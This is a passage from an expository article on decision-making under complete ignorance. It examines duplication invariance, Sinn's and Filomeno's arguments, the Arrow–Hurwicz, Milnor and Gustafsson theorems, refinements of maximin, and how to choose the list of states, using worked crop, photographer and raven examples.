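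On Norton's view, "dry summer" gets the same degree of belief whether the grower enters it in a decision table once or twice. This supports duplication invariance, but the view goes further, because belief also stays the same under refinement. The view doesn't determine what the grower should plant. Norton admits that this state of ignorance resists Bayesian updating, the usual way of revising probabilities on new evidence, and that one may wonder how useful it is. He replies that the same state of ignorance already appears in an inductive logic for indeterministic physical systems.

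### Sinn's argument for equal probabilities

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, argues that ignorance does lead to equal probabilities. He uses two of the axioms behind expected utility. The ordering axiom requires a consistent ranking of all acts. The independence axiom implies that if two prizes are equally good, replacing one with the other in a lottery leaves the lottery equally good. For two states, the argument has four steps:

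1. Rice yields 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one. Imagine a ticket that yields 2 in a wet summer and 8 in a dry one. A grower who is completely ignorant about the weather must find rice and the ticket equally good, because a preference would show that he thinks one summer more plausible.
2. A fair coin now decides whether he gets rice or the ticket. By independence, this gamble is as good as one that gives him rice on both sides of the coin, which is simply rice.
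3. If p is the unknown probability of a wet summer, the gamble yields 8 with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is.
4. Rice is therefore exactly as good as a known half chance of 8 and a half chance of 2.

With n states, Sinn uses n tickets, each with the prizes shifted one state along from the ticket before, and a random machine that picks each ticket with probability 1/n. The chooser must then value the act as if each state had a known probability of 1/n.

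The coin comes from Howard Raiffa's reply to Daniel Ellsberg. In Sinn's version of Ellsberg's game, a player names black or white and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out of an urn. People usually pay more to play when they know the urn holds equal numbers of each colour than when they don't know the mix. Raiffa proposes tossing a coin to choose the colour for the unknown urn, which makes the chance of winning exactly 1/2. Since players typically say they would pay no more for the version with the coin, Sinn concludes that their lower price for the unknown urn is a mistake.

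The first step holds for a completely ignorant chooser, provided the prizes include everything he cares about. Sinn gives the example of a driver who would rather receive $800 after an accident than without one. The preference disappears once the outcome includes the $1,000 loss from the accident.

The second step is more doubtful. A grower who follows maximin agrees that rice and the ticket are equally good, since each has a worst outcome of 2. But the coin in the gamble hedges against the weather. It gives him an even chance of 8 or 2 in either summer, which is worth 5, so he prefers the gamble to rice. He could accept the second step by valuing each side of the coin separately, at 2, but he would then reject the fourth, because he would value a known even chance of 8 or 2 at 5. Sinn says that the independence axiom is almost universally accepted, but it is harder to accept for a lottery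 whose prizes have unknown chances of their own than for one in which every chance is known.

Even if we grant both axioms, the argument takes the list of states as given. If the grower lists the dry summer twice, there are three tickets, and rice becomes as good as a one-third chance of 8 and a two-thirds chance of 2. If he were indifferent in the way Sinn requires on both lists, he would have to value a half chance of 8 and a one-third chance of 8 equally, with 2 as the alternative each time. He clearly shouldn't value them equally. The argument can supply probabilities for a given list but cannot show that the list is the right one.

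Sinn replies that he is looking for subjective probabilities. His example is Jean d'Alembert, who divided two throws of a coin into three cases: heads on the first throw, tails then heads, and tails then tails. Sinn says that if d'Alembert sees no reason to think one case more plausible than another, he should give each a probability of 1/3. A tree diagram of the throws would have shown him that the first case is more likely and that the correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

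Savage posed a harder case, in which someone draws two balls from an urn that contains two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. The probability of drawing one of each is 1/3 if we list these three possibilities, but 1/2 if we count "white, black" and "black, white" separately. Sinn suggests giving the two lists equal weight, which makes the probability 5/12. But then duplicating a list changes the answer, just as duplicating a state did. If we entered the longer list twice, perhaps with the draws in a different order, the same method would give (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 4/9.

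### More possibilities, more confidence

Filomeno accepts that an ignorant chooser has no precise probabilities, but still thinks the number of possibilities matters. Suppose Indiana Jones knows the treasure is in one of ten chests and has no evidence about which. One path leads to two chests and another to the other eight. Filomeno thinks Indiana should be more confident that the treasure is on the path with eight, but shouldn't put the probability at 0.8 or say how much more confident he is.

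Filomeno limits this to what he calls classical ignorance, in which the chooser knows what the possibilities are but has no evidence about which is true. In total ignorance, the chooser doesn't know which possibilities are real, which for Filomeno means having an objective chance above zero. He thinks duplication invariance holds in total ignorance, but that in classical ignorance merging identical columns can discard useful information.

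His simplest argument is that if Indiana can search chests 1, 2 and 3, he has every opportunity he would have with chests 1 and 2, and one more. This is a strong objection to Norton's view, which gives both groups the same degree of belief. But Indiana can't use the argument to compare two chests with eight different ones, because the treasure could be almost certain to be in one of the two.

We could fill this gap by assuming that any two groups of the same size deserve equal confidence. Chests 1 and 2 would then deserve the same confidence as chests 3 and 4, which are part of the group of eight. Filomeno doesn't make this assumption, because he thinks Indiana should suspend judgement about groups of equal size. Instead he applies leximin to the accuracy of Indiana's beliefs. Favouring the path with two chests would be wrong in eight cases, while favouring the other would be wrong in two.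 The worst cases are equally bad, so leximin ranks the belief that is wrong in fewer cases higher.

Filomeno acknowledges that merging identical columns would remove this advantage. He defends leximin as a finer version of maximin that uses information maximin ignores. However, leximin breaks the tie by counting columns, so it cannot show someone who doubts that the number of columns matters that it does. Other refinements of maximin, including Nehama's MINthenMAX, break ties without counting.

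Filomeno's view also raises the question of whether the number of possibilities is itself evidence. He mostly describes his norm as going beyond the evidence, but allows that knowing which possibilities are real might count as evidence of a tenuous kind. The cave does contain ten chests, but Indiana could also divide chest 1 into left and right halves. If the treasure has some chance of being in each half, both are real possibilities by Filomeno's definition, and the count rises to eleven. The number can be evidence only if something makes the chest the right unit to count, and proposals for a privileged partition are meant to supply such a unit.

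### Is anyone completely ignorant?

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign at least vague or indeterminate probabilities to the states. He imagines that you find a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion, who knows no more about the bag than you do, offers you a million pounds unless it contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." inscribed on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. Under maximin, which Schwarz calls a terrible rule, you should refuse because losing a penny is the worst outcome.

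But you do know something about the bag, because red tetrahedra with green initials are rare in parks. The example therefore shows that maximin is a bad rule for someone with that sort of background knowledge, but not that complete ignorance is impossible. Schwarz argues more generally that agents can always assign probabilities because there is no good way to decide without them. He admits that he hasn't shown that every rule for ignorance is terrible, and says it isn't obvious that giving up duplication invariance is always terrible.

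Schwarz also doubts that the Laplace rule with a well-chosen list of states is a rule for ignorance, because it tells the chooser to adopt degrees of belief and then act on them. If he is right, choosers still have to decide how to arrive at their probabilities, but duplicates cause no further trouble after that. The same is true of vague probabilities, since the two entries for a dry summer can split any figure within a range such as 40 to 70 per cent.

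### What changes with some evidence

Several of these arguments fail once the chooser has evidence about the states. If the grower thinks a dry summer is even slightly more likely than a wet one, he will prefer the reversed ticket over rice, and Sinn's argument fails at its first step. Norton's code books no longer leave belief unchanged, because "dry" is now more credible than "not dry". Footprints leading to chest 1 would give Indiana a reason to take the path with only two chests, whatever the count.

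Maskin's claim is about complete ignorance, so it does not directly apply to a chooser with evidence. Nehama's argument also depends on the player knowing only the outcomes, but he notes that merging states a player cannot tell apart is harmless in a Bayesian setting, since a single lottery can replace them. If Alice knows that each of the three brothers is equally likely to be her date, she can merge the two who love Stravinsky into one column with a probability of 2/3. She would go wrong only if she then gave each of the two remaining columns a probability of 1/2.

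The argument from irrelevant news does not assume complete ignorance. An investor with a rough forecast for the economy also has no reason to sell a stock because of news about Mars.

Congar and Merlin suggest reasons for the requirement that are unrelated to ignorance. In voting, ignoring how many people share a ranking makes sense if the aim is to find a compromise or protect a minority. For experts' rankings, it makes sense if the range of disagreement matters more than the number of experts on each side. But if the experts reached their views independently and the aim is to find out who is right, five who agree usually provide more evidence than one, and removing the four duplicates would discard the extra evidence.

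## What the requirement costs

For a chooser who knows nothing about the states, duplication invariance and a few other modest-looking axioms together force a rule to ignore everything about an act except its best and worst outcomes. Slightly strengthening one of those other axioms makes the set impossible for any rule to satisfy.

### Only the best and worst outcomes count

Arrow and Hurwicz proved the first of these results. In Maskin's restatement it combines duplication invariance with three other axioms:

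- **Consistent ordering:** the rule ranks all the acts, with ties allowed, and the ranking of any two doesn't depend on which others are available.
- **Weak dominance:** an act at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.
- **Symmetry:** relabelling the states makes no difference.

A rule that satisfies all four axioms can compare acts only by their worst outcome, m, and their best outcome, M. It may weigh the two in many ways, provided that an act ranks at least as high as another whenever its worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. Conversely, every rule of this kind satisfies the axioms.

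The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified proof in his 2020 blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. A triple of utilities represents an act with three states, and n is any number between m and M.

1. Compare (m, M, M) with (M, m, m). The second and third states are duplicates, and merging them leaves (m, M) and (M, m). These differ only in which state has which outcome, so by symmetry they are equally good. By duplication invariance, so are the original two acts.
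2. By symmetry again, (M, m, m) is as good as (m, m, M). Therefore (m, M, M) is as good as (m, m, M).
3. By weak dominance, (m, n, M) is no better than (m, M, M) and no worse than (m, m, M). Those two are equally good, so (m, n, M) is as good as both.

The middle outcome therefore makes no difference, so an act that yields 0, 9 and 10 is as good as one that yields 0, 1 and 10. The argument also works for longer lists. With a hundred states, an act that yields 10 in ninety-nine and 0 in the other is as good as an act that yields 0 in ninety-nine and 10 in the other, because the ninety-nine identical columns merge into one.

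Someone who thinks the length of the list is arbitrary may accept this, since on that view "ninety-nine states out of a hundred" means nothing. Another consequence of the theorem is harder to accept. Adding the flood that ruins either crop made maximin rank rice and millet equally. Suppose the grower also adds a state in which a compensation scheme pays him 20 whatever he plants. Rice now yields 8, 2, 0 and 20, and millet yields 1, 7, 0 and 20. The crops have the same worst and best outcomes, so every rule that satisfies the four axioms ranks them equally. These rules would do so even if rice were better than millet in both of the original states.

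Pettigrew finds it remarkable that axioms that look so weak lead to such a strong restriction. He likes Hurwicz's approach but now thinks it is too restrictive to consider only the best and worst cases. A reader of his post concluded that a chooser who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and worst.

The problem remains even without a list of states. Ben Larbi and colleagues reach much the same result for choices in which each act comes only with a set of possible consequences. They need just one axiom besides consistency between larger and smaller sets of acts. Under this axiom, if every consequence of one act is at least as good as every consequence of another, the first act must still be at least as good as the second after the same consequence is added to both.

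Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Adding C to the sets {A} and {A, B} shows that {A, C} is at least as good as {A, B, C}. Adding A to {B, C} and {C} shows that {A, B, C} is at least as good as {A, C}. So {A, C} and {A, B, C} are equally good, and B makes no difference.

### Milnor's three characterisations

A large family of rules satisfies the axioms of the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem. Milnor found further axioms that single out individual rules in this family, and a different set that singles out the Laplace rule, which is outside the family. The table follows Maskin's statement of these theorems. A tick means the characterisation uses the axiom.

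| Axiom | Content | Hurwicz rule | Maximin | Laplace rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent ordering | The rule ranks all acts, and other available acts don't affect the ranking of two. | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Strict dominance | An act that is better in every state ranks higher. | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the states makes no difference. | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Continuity | If an act is optimal in a series of tables whose entries approach those of a final table, it is optimal in the final table. | ✓ | ✓ | |
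| Duplication invariance | Adding or deleting a duplicate state makes no difference. | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Linearity | Multiplying all utilities by one positive number, or adding one number to all of them, makes no difference. | ✓ | | |
| Convexity | If two acts are optimal, so is any available act that yields the average of their utilities in every state. | | ✓ | |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every entry in one column makes no difference. | | | ✓ |

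A rule may satisfy an axiom even if its entry for that axiom is blank. Maximin satisfies linearity, for instance, and the Laplace rule satisfies continuity. But the Laplace rule does violate duplication invariance, and maximin and the Hurwicz rule do violate column linearity.

Linearity makes the weight on the worst outcome the same whatever the stakes. If a chooser is indifferent between an act that yields 0 or 1 and a certain 3/8, multiplying each outcome by 6 and adding 2 shows that an act that yields 2 or 8 is as good as a certain 4.25. One comparison therefore fixes the value of every pair of worst and best outcomes. Without continuity, the optimal acts must still have the highest Hurwicz score, but the rule may break ties between them.

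The argument for maximin starts with two acts, one yielding 0, 0 and 8 and the other 0, 8 and 0, which are equally good by symmetry. Their average yields 0, 4 and 4, and by convexity it is at least as good as either. It cannot be better, because its best outcome is lower and its worst is the same. A best outcome of 8 is therefore worth no more than a best outcome of 4 when the worst is 0. Repeating the argument halves the best outcome again, to 2, then 1, and so on towards 0. By continuity, an act with a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 8 is as good as a certain 0, so only the worst outcome counts. A Hurwicz chooser with an α of 1/2 rejects convexity at the start, since he scores the first two acts at 4 and their average at 2.

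The Hurwicz rule has another drawback when choices come in stages. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, notes that other researchers have found it dynamically inconsistent, which means that a chooser may abandon his plan as information arrives. Suppose α is 1/2, and one act yields 0, 10 and 10 in three states while another yields 4, 4 and 10. The chooser prefers the second act in advance, by 7 to 5. If he then learns that the third state is false, he prefers the first, by 5 to 4. If he learns instead that the third state is true, he is indifferent, so neither finding supports his original preference.

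Under column linearity, promising the grower ten extra units in a dry summer, whatever he plants, doesn't change how the crops rank. He can therefore subtract from each column whatever both crops have in common. Rice yields 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, while millet yields 1 and 7. Subtracting 1 from the wet column and 2 from the dry one leaves rice with 7 and 0 and millet with 0 and 5. By symmetry, 5 in a dry summer is as good as 5 in a wet one, so rice ranks higher, 7 against 5. Rice also has the higher total, 10 against 8. With more states, the same steps add up each crop's advantages state by state, so a state entered twice counts twice.

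Milnor's theorem for the Laplace rule implies that no rule satisfies all five of consistent ordering, strict dominance, symmetry, column linearity and duplication invariance. The Laplace rule is the only one that satisfies the first four, and it violates the fifth. A chooser who keeps the first three must let his decision depend on duplicate states or on a bonus that every act receives in a given state. Minimax regret ignores both but violates consistent ordering.

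Maskin gives another characterisation of the Laplace rule. He replaces column linearity with the requirement that adding a state in which all acts have the same outcome, such as the flood, makes no difference, and he strengthens strict dominance. His theorem lists continuity but omits linearity, which his proof uses. The theorem needs linearity, because a rule that adds up the square roots of positive utilities also satisfies the other axioms.

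### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson shows that duplication invariance conflicts with four other conditions:

- **Expansion consistency:** making another act available doesn't change how two acts compare.
- **Pairwise state symmetry:** two acts are equally good if they are the only ones available and differ only by swapping their outcomes between two states, neither of which the chooser thinks more probable than the other.
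- **Strong dominance:** an act at least as good in every state and better in some state is preferred.
- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Milnor called strict dominance "Strong Domination", but Gustafsson calls it the weak principle because it is logically weaker than strong dominance.

The proof starts with a table that he calls Situation Three:

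| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 |

The acts differ only by a swap between the two states, so by pairwise state symmetry they are equally good. Situation Four splits S2 into duplicates:

| | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

By duplication invariance, o1 and o2 are still equally good. Situation Five adds a third act:

| | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
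|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By expansion consistency, the new act cannot disturb the tie between o1 and o2. Situation Six then removes o1:

| | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These two acts differ only by a swap between S1 and S2″, so they are equally good by pairwise state symmetry. They are also equally good in Situation Five, by expansion consistency. In that situation o1 is as good as o2, and o2 is as good as o3, so o1 is as good as o3 by transitivity. But o3 yields the same as o1 in S1 and S2″ and more in S2′, so strong dominance requires that o3 be preferred to o1. The five conditions therefore cannot all hold.

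S2′ and S2″ are duplicates in Situation Four but not in Situation Five, because o3 has different outcomes in the two states. The proof applies duplication invariance while only o1 and o2 are available, then uses expansion consistency to extend the tie to the larger table. A chooser who required duplicates to match for every possible act, available or not, could block the proof at Situation Four.

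Pettigrew observed in his 2020 post that his version of the Arrow–Hurwicz axioms becomes inconsistent if strong dominance replaces weak dominance, because under the theorem, acts with the same best and worst outcomes rank equally. In Situation Five, o1 and o3 both have a best outcome of 2 and a worst of 1. Pettigrew heard from Gustafsson after publishing the post, and noted that they had reached similar points by slightly different routes.

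Gustafsson's proof concerns a tie, but under any rule that satisfies the other four conditions, duplicates can also reverse a preference. In Situation Four, those conditions require the chooser to prefer o2 to o1, since o2 is as good as o3, which dominates o1. Adding two more copies of S1 means that o1 yields 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and o2 yields 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Swapping outcomes between states turns o2 into an equally good act that yields 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. That act is worse than o1 in the third state and equal in the others, so the chooser must now prefer o1. When there are only two levels of utility, any rule that satisfies the four conditions in effect ranks acts by the number of states in which they do well.

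The theorem doesn't rule out expected utility with given probabilities. If S1 and S2 have a probability of 1/2 each and S2 splits evenly, then S1 is twice as probable as S2″, so pairwise state symmetry doesn't apply in Situation Six. The expected utilities of o1, o2 and o3 are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.75. Expected utility satisfies all five conditions, provided every state has positive probability.

### Breaking maximin's ties without counting

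Maximin satisfies duplication invariance but often ranks very different acts equally. Nehama gives an example in which two people try to meet on a street with four meeting points. The first will go to one end or the other, and the second has no idea which. Wherever the second person goes, the worst outcome is that they miss each other. Maximin therefore ranks all four points equally, including the two in the middle, where they would certainly miss each other.

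MINthenMAX breaks ties between worst outcomes by comparing best outcomes. It rules out the middle points, because only the ends offer a chance of meeting, and picks whichever end the second person would rather meet at. Ben Larbi and colleagues list the same rule under the name "Minmax".

Nehama proves that no rule can refine maximin further under the Arrow–Hurwicz axioms, where refining it means keeping all its strict preferences and breaking some of its ties. This is because the axioms let a rule use only the worst and best outcomes, so when the worst outcomes are equal, it can compare only the best. MINthenMAX therefore still ranks o1 and o3 equally in Situation Five, which violates strong dominance.

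MINthenMAX also violates continuity. It ranks a crop that yields 0.001 or 1 above a crop that yields 0 or 10. The ranking holds however small the first crop's lower yield is, but reverses if that yield becomes 0. In Nehama's framework, the rule can also leave a game without an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player wants to depart alone. Under maximin, the same framework always has an equilibrium if players may choose their acts at random.

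Barberà and Jackson's protective criterion breaks ties differently. To compare two acts, the chooser sets aside every state in which both acts have the same outcome, then applies maximin to the rest. Suppose rice yields 8, 2 and 0 in a wet summer, a dry summer and a flood, while millet yields 1, 9 and 0. Maximin ranks them equally because both have a worst outcome of 0. The protective criterion sets aside the flood and ranks rice first, since its worst remaining outcome is 2 and millet's is 1. MINthenMAX ranks millet first, since its best outcome is 9 and rice's is 8.

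The protective criterion also ignores duplicates. If the acts have the same outcome in a state, the criterion sets aside that state and any copies of it. A copy of any other state repeats outcomes already in the comparison, so neither act's worst remaining outcome changes. The criterion satisfies strong dominance too, because the dominating act is better in every state that remains after ties are removed.

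The criterion instead violates transitivity, as Situation Five shows. No state gives o1 and o2 the same outcome, and both have a worst outcome of 1, so they tie. When comparing o2 and o3, the chooser sets aside S2′, and they tie as well. When comparing o1 and o3, only S2′ remains, where o3 yields 2 and o1 yields 1, so the chooser prefers o3. Transitivity fails only where ties are involved. If the criterion ranks x strictly above y and y strictly above z, it also ranks x strictly above z, a weaker property called quasi-transitivity.

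According to Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, the protective criterion satisfies all but two of the axioms in their characterisation of maximin: continuity and a condition that requires some act to be chosen whenever maximin would choose one. But one of the other axioms requires choices from larger and smaller sets of acts to agree. If the protective chooser accepts every act that no other beats, he accepts o2 and o3 in Situation Five, but accepts o1 and o2 when only those two are available. Adding o3 breaks the tie between o1 and o2, so on this reading the criterion violates that axiom too.

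Requiring only quasi-transitivity doesn't allow many more rules. Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, combine it with duplication invariance, a strong version of dominance, insensitivity to the scale of utility, and Savage's independence axiom, which requires the chooser to disregard states in which two acts have the same outcome when comparing them. Only three rules satisfy all of these conditions. One is the protective criterion, and another is its optimistic counterpart, which they call "hazardous". The third ranks one act strictly above another only if both of the other rules do.

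### Which conditions each rule violates

The table below shows which of Gustafsson's five conditions each rule violates. Gustafsson lists the violations for every rule except MINthenMAX, whose violation follows from the fact that it considers only the best and worst outcomes.

| Rule | Violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Strong dominance | Ties o1 and o3 in Situation Five |
| Hurwicz rule | Strong dominance | The same tie |
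| MINthenMAX | Strong dominance | The same tie |
| Leximin | Duplication invariance | Ties o1 and o2 in Situation Three, but prefers o2 in Situation Four |
| Laplace rule | Duplication invariance | The same change |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and expansion consistency | Ties o1 and o3 in Situation Five; changes its ranking when sorghum becomes available |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity | In Situation Five, ties o1 with o2 and o2 with o3, but prefers o3 to o1 |

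Sorghum is a third crop that yields 0 in a wet summer and 12 in a dry one. Minimax regret ranks rice first when the only options are rice and millet. Adding sorghum raises the best dry-summer yield from 7 to 12, so the largest regret becomes 10 for rice, 7 for millet and 8 for sorghum. The grower therefore switches from rice to millet, even though he doesn't plant sorghum.

Gustafsson also considers a version of the Laplace rule that gives equal probability to each distinct outcome of an act instead of to each state, so duplicate states would have no effect. But if outcomes with equal utility count as the same outcome, o1 and o3 in Situation Five both have just the outcomes 1 and 2. The revised rule then ranks them equally, which violates strong dominance.

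### Does the objection prove too much?

The usual objection to the Laplace rule is that it is sensitive to duplicate states. Gustafsson replies that this objection "proves too much", because every plausible rule for ignorance has the same problem. His main target is Binmore, who according to Gustafsson treats duplication invariance as indispensable, although Filomeno interprets Binmore the opposite way. The axioms Gustafsson attributes to Binmore include strict but not strong dominance, and maximin satisfies all of them. Gustafsson's reply therefore depends on strengthening strict dominance to strong dominance, as well as on the other three conditions.

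Strong dominance is hard to give up. Gustafsson argues that the same thought supports both principles, namely that an act with at least one advantage and no disadvantage should be preferred. Schwarz, in his 2023 reply to Gustafsson, cites Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* for the view that risk-averse agents needn't comply. But risk aversion is no reason to decline o3 in Situation Five, since o3 does at least as well as o1 in every state.

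Another defence appeals to the purpose of caution. Mosquera and colleagues describe a case with infinitely many states in which maximin violates even strict dominance. The acts and states are numbered with the integers, and a higher-numbered act is better in every state. But the outcomes of every act come arbitrarily close to the same lower bound, so maximin ranks all the acts equally. A referee objected that nobody should choose an act that is worse in every state. Mosquera and colleagues replied that cautious choice aims to avoid disaster, not to achieve the best outcome. That explains why a cautious chooser would look at the worst case first, but it gives no reason to turn down an act that is better in every state.

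He could accept the improvement by discarding dominated acts before applying maximin, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* did with one of its five stocks. In Situation Five he would then discard o1 and accept either o2 or o3. If o3 were unavailable, he would accept either o1 or o2. This violates expansion consistency, but only mildly, because the act that makes him reject o1 is plainly better than o1. Minimax regret's switch from rice to millet is harder to defend, since sorghum dominates neither crop.

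Schwarz also reports an objection to expansion consistency from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that polite people may violate it. For example, a guest might leave the last cake on the plate but take one if there were two. Schwarz answers both this objection and Buchak's by imagining an agent who cares only about immediate pleasure. Neither politeness nor attitudes to risk affect this agent. One might still expect the agent's choices under ignorance to satisfy all five conditions, but the conditions cannot all be satisfied together.

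Pairwise state symmetry treats S1 and S2 as if they were equally probable, but it does not presuppose the Laplace rule, since Gustafsson points out that maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy it. The proof, however, uses it in a way that no probabilities could support. S1 would have to be as probable as S2 in Situation Three and as probable as S2″ in Situation Six, which leaves no probability for S2′. Norton's account of ignorance allows this, because a state and a part of it can deserve the same degree of belief. A chooser can reject the tie in Situation Six if he thinks that S2″ must be less probable than S1 because it is only part of S2, but this compares the states by probability, which a completely ignorant chooser cannot do.

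The remaining condition is transitivity, and the protective criterion may lose less here than it seems to. We can read its ties as gaps, in which the chooser has no preference between the acts but doesn't regard them as equally good. Its preferences are then transitive but incomplete, and they satisfy the other conditions if symmetry requires only that neither act be preferred. Gustafsson doubts that a gap is rational when two acts differ only by a swap, because each advantage of one exactly matches an advantage of the other. He adds that the main rivals to the Laplace rule rank every pair of acts, as Binmore's axioms also require, so his reply to them stands. That reply has less force against someone who never expected to rank every pair of acts under ignorance.

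By Gustafsson's theorem, someone who defends leximin or insists on all four of his other conditions cannot consistently object to the Laplace rule because duplicating a state can change its verdict. The objection is still consistent for someone willing to give up strong dominance or completeness.

A chooser who gives up duplication invariance can still limit the influence of duplicates. Under leximin, the number of duplicates can affect the choice between two acts only when they have the same worst outcome. If the chooser applies MINthenMAX first and uses leximin only to break the remaining ties, the number can matter only when the acts have the same best outcome as well. This combined rule satisfies Gustafsson's other four conditions.

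## Choosing the list of states when the count matters

The Laplace rule can give different advice on different lists of states, so anyone who keeps it needs a reason for choosing a list. The obvious choice is to merge all duplicates, which makes the advice depend on when the chooser merges them and which acts are available. Other proposals separate states by what could ever depend on them, or by what the evidence supports. A chooser can also give up the single probability distribution that makes the count matter.

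### Merging before or after assigning probabilities

Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, imagines a photographer who hears that the actress Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York, and who knows nothing about the probabilities. He can stay in America or fly to Paris. The forum thread *Rival formalizations of a decision problem* quotes the example, with these payoffs (here in thousands of dollars):

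| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to Paris | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The two American columns are identical. If the photographer gives each city a probability of 1/3 and then merges these columns, their probabilities add up to 2/3 for America. Staying is then worth about $6,667 on average and going about $5,667, so he should stay. But if he merges the columns first and then gives Paris and America 1/2 each, staying is worth $5,000 and going $5,500, so he should go. Peterson calls the two tables rival formalizations and suggests that they may be equally reasonable.

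The photographer uses two rules, the principle of insufficient reason and a merger rule that collapses duplicate states. *Transformative Decision Rules Foundations and Applications*, a doctoral thesis, classes both as "transformative" rules, which alter the representation of a problem. *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (2005) gives an axiom that characterises the sets of such rules that can be applied in any order without changing the result. The example shows that the order of the photographer's two rules does change the result.

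One commenter in the thread argues that the photographer should merge states before assigning probabilities, because the merger rule adds probabilities only if they are known, and he doesn't know that each city has a probability of 1/3. Another replies that merging first discards the information that Los Angeles and New York are two cities. A third asks what would happen if someone divided Paris into two districts. With four columns at 1/4 each, Paris would have a probability of 1/2 and the photographer should go, even if he assigned probabilities before merging.

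A more practical suggestion is to work backwards from the decision. If p is the probability of Paris, staying is worth 10 − 10p and going is worth 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p, so staying is better when p is below 4/9. (The commenter who made the suggestion gives 4/11, because of a sign error.) The photographer can then ask whether the probability of Paris is above or below 4/9, instead of asking how many columns to give America. He may not be able to answer, but he will know which lists lead to which act.

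### Merging duplicates among the available acts

If the photographer always merges duplicates before assigning probabilities, the Laplace rule passes the duplication test, because merging removes any extra copy before it can affect an average. By Gustafsson's impossibility theorem, the revised rule must violate another of his conditions, and it violates expansion consistency.

With only two acts available, the photographer merges the American columns and prefers going to Paris. An airline then offers him a flight to New York, which would leave him with nothing if Roberts is in Paris, $2,000 if she is in Los Angeles and $9,000 if she is in New York. He would never take it, since staying is at least as good wherever she is. But the flight's outcome depends on which American city she is in, so the American columns are no longer duplicates. He now assigns each of the three states a probability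 of 1/3 and prefers staying to going to Paris. If the airline withdraws the offer, he again prefers going to Paris.

He could try to avoid this by discarding dominated acts before merging. That works for this flight, but it would fail if the flight left him with $12,000 when Roberts is in New York. No other act would then dominate the flight, and its payoffs would still differ between the two American cities. It would again reverse the ranking of the other two acts, even though its average of about $4,667 is the lowest of the three and it isn't worth choosing.

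### Separating states by possible acts

Gustafsson avoids this problem by considering possible acts instead of available ones. He suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. The New York flight was possible before the airline offered it, so Los Angeles and New York were already distinct, and the offer doesn't change the list of states.

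Identifying duplicate states requires a way to tell when outcomes differ. If outcomes were described completely, every pair of states would be distinct. For example, rice harvested in an El Niño year differs in some respect from rice harvested in any other year. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He adapts this from the philosopher John Broome's principle that outcomes are distinct if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. Unlike Broome's principle, Gustafsson's can treat outcomes as distinct when rationality forbids both preference and indifference, as it might if the outcomes were too different to compare.

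Gustafsson admits that his proposal would probably "explode" the number of states. However the grower splits a dry summer in two, some possible act probably has different outcomes in the two parts, such as a bet on whether El Niño occurs. Another bet could split each part again, with no obvious end. The Laplace rule divides by the number of states, and this procedure may never produce a final number, a problem Gustafsson leaves unsolved.

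One might stop the multiplication by limiting which acts are possible. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give each state its own set of possible outcomes. A firm might be able to earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, but 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. The firm can then add an act to the table only if the act's payoff in each state comes from that state's set. Puppe and Schlag require a duplicate state to have both the same entries and the same set of possible outcomes as the original.

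These limits would merge few states. Suppose a dry summer allows yields of 2 and 7, and the grower splits it into two parts that allow the same yields. If every combination of allowed yields is a possible act, one act yields 2 in the first part and 7 in the second. By Gustafsson's principle, the two parts are therefore distinct, and the same holds if the grower splits them again. Splitting stops adding to the count only when a state allows a single outcome.

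The case for equal probabilities is also weaker when states have separate sets of possible outcomes. Puppe and Schlag point out that symmetry cannot be used to compare a recession with a boom if no payoff is possible in both. Swapping the payoffs would produce an act that earns boom profits in a recession, which their framework excludes. Sinn's argument for equal probabilities relies on such a swap, so it could not be applied in this case.

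### The thousand ravens

A very long list of states need not cause trouble by itself. If every further question divided each state into the same number of parts, the proportions between the states would stay the same, and so would the Laplace rule's result. Uneven splits cause the trouble, as Schwarz shows with an example about ravens.

Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black. Deal A pays £1 if the next raven is black, and deal B pays £1 if it isn't. The proposal counts each colour as a separate state, because possible acts could have different outcomes for each colour. A raven can be non-black in more ways than it can be black, so the Laplace rule recommends deal B.

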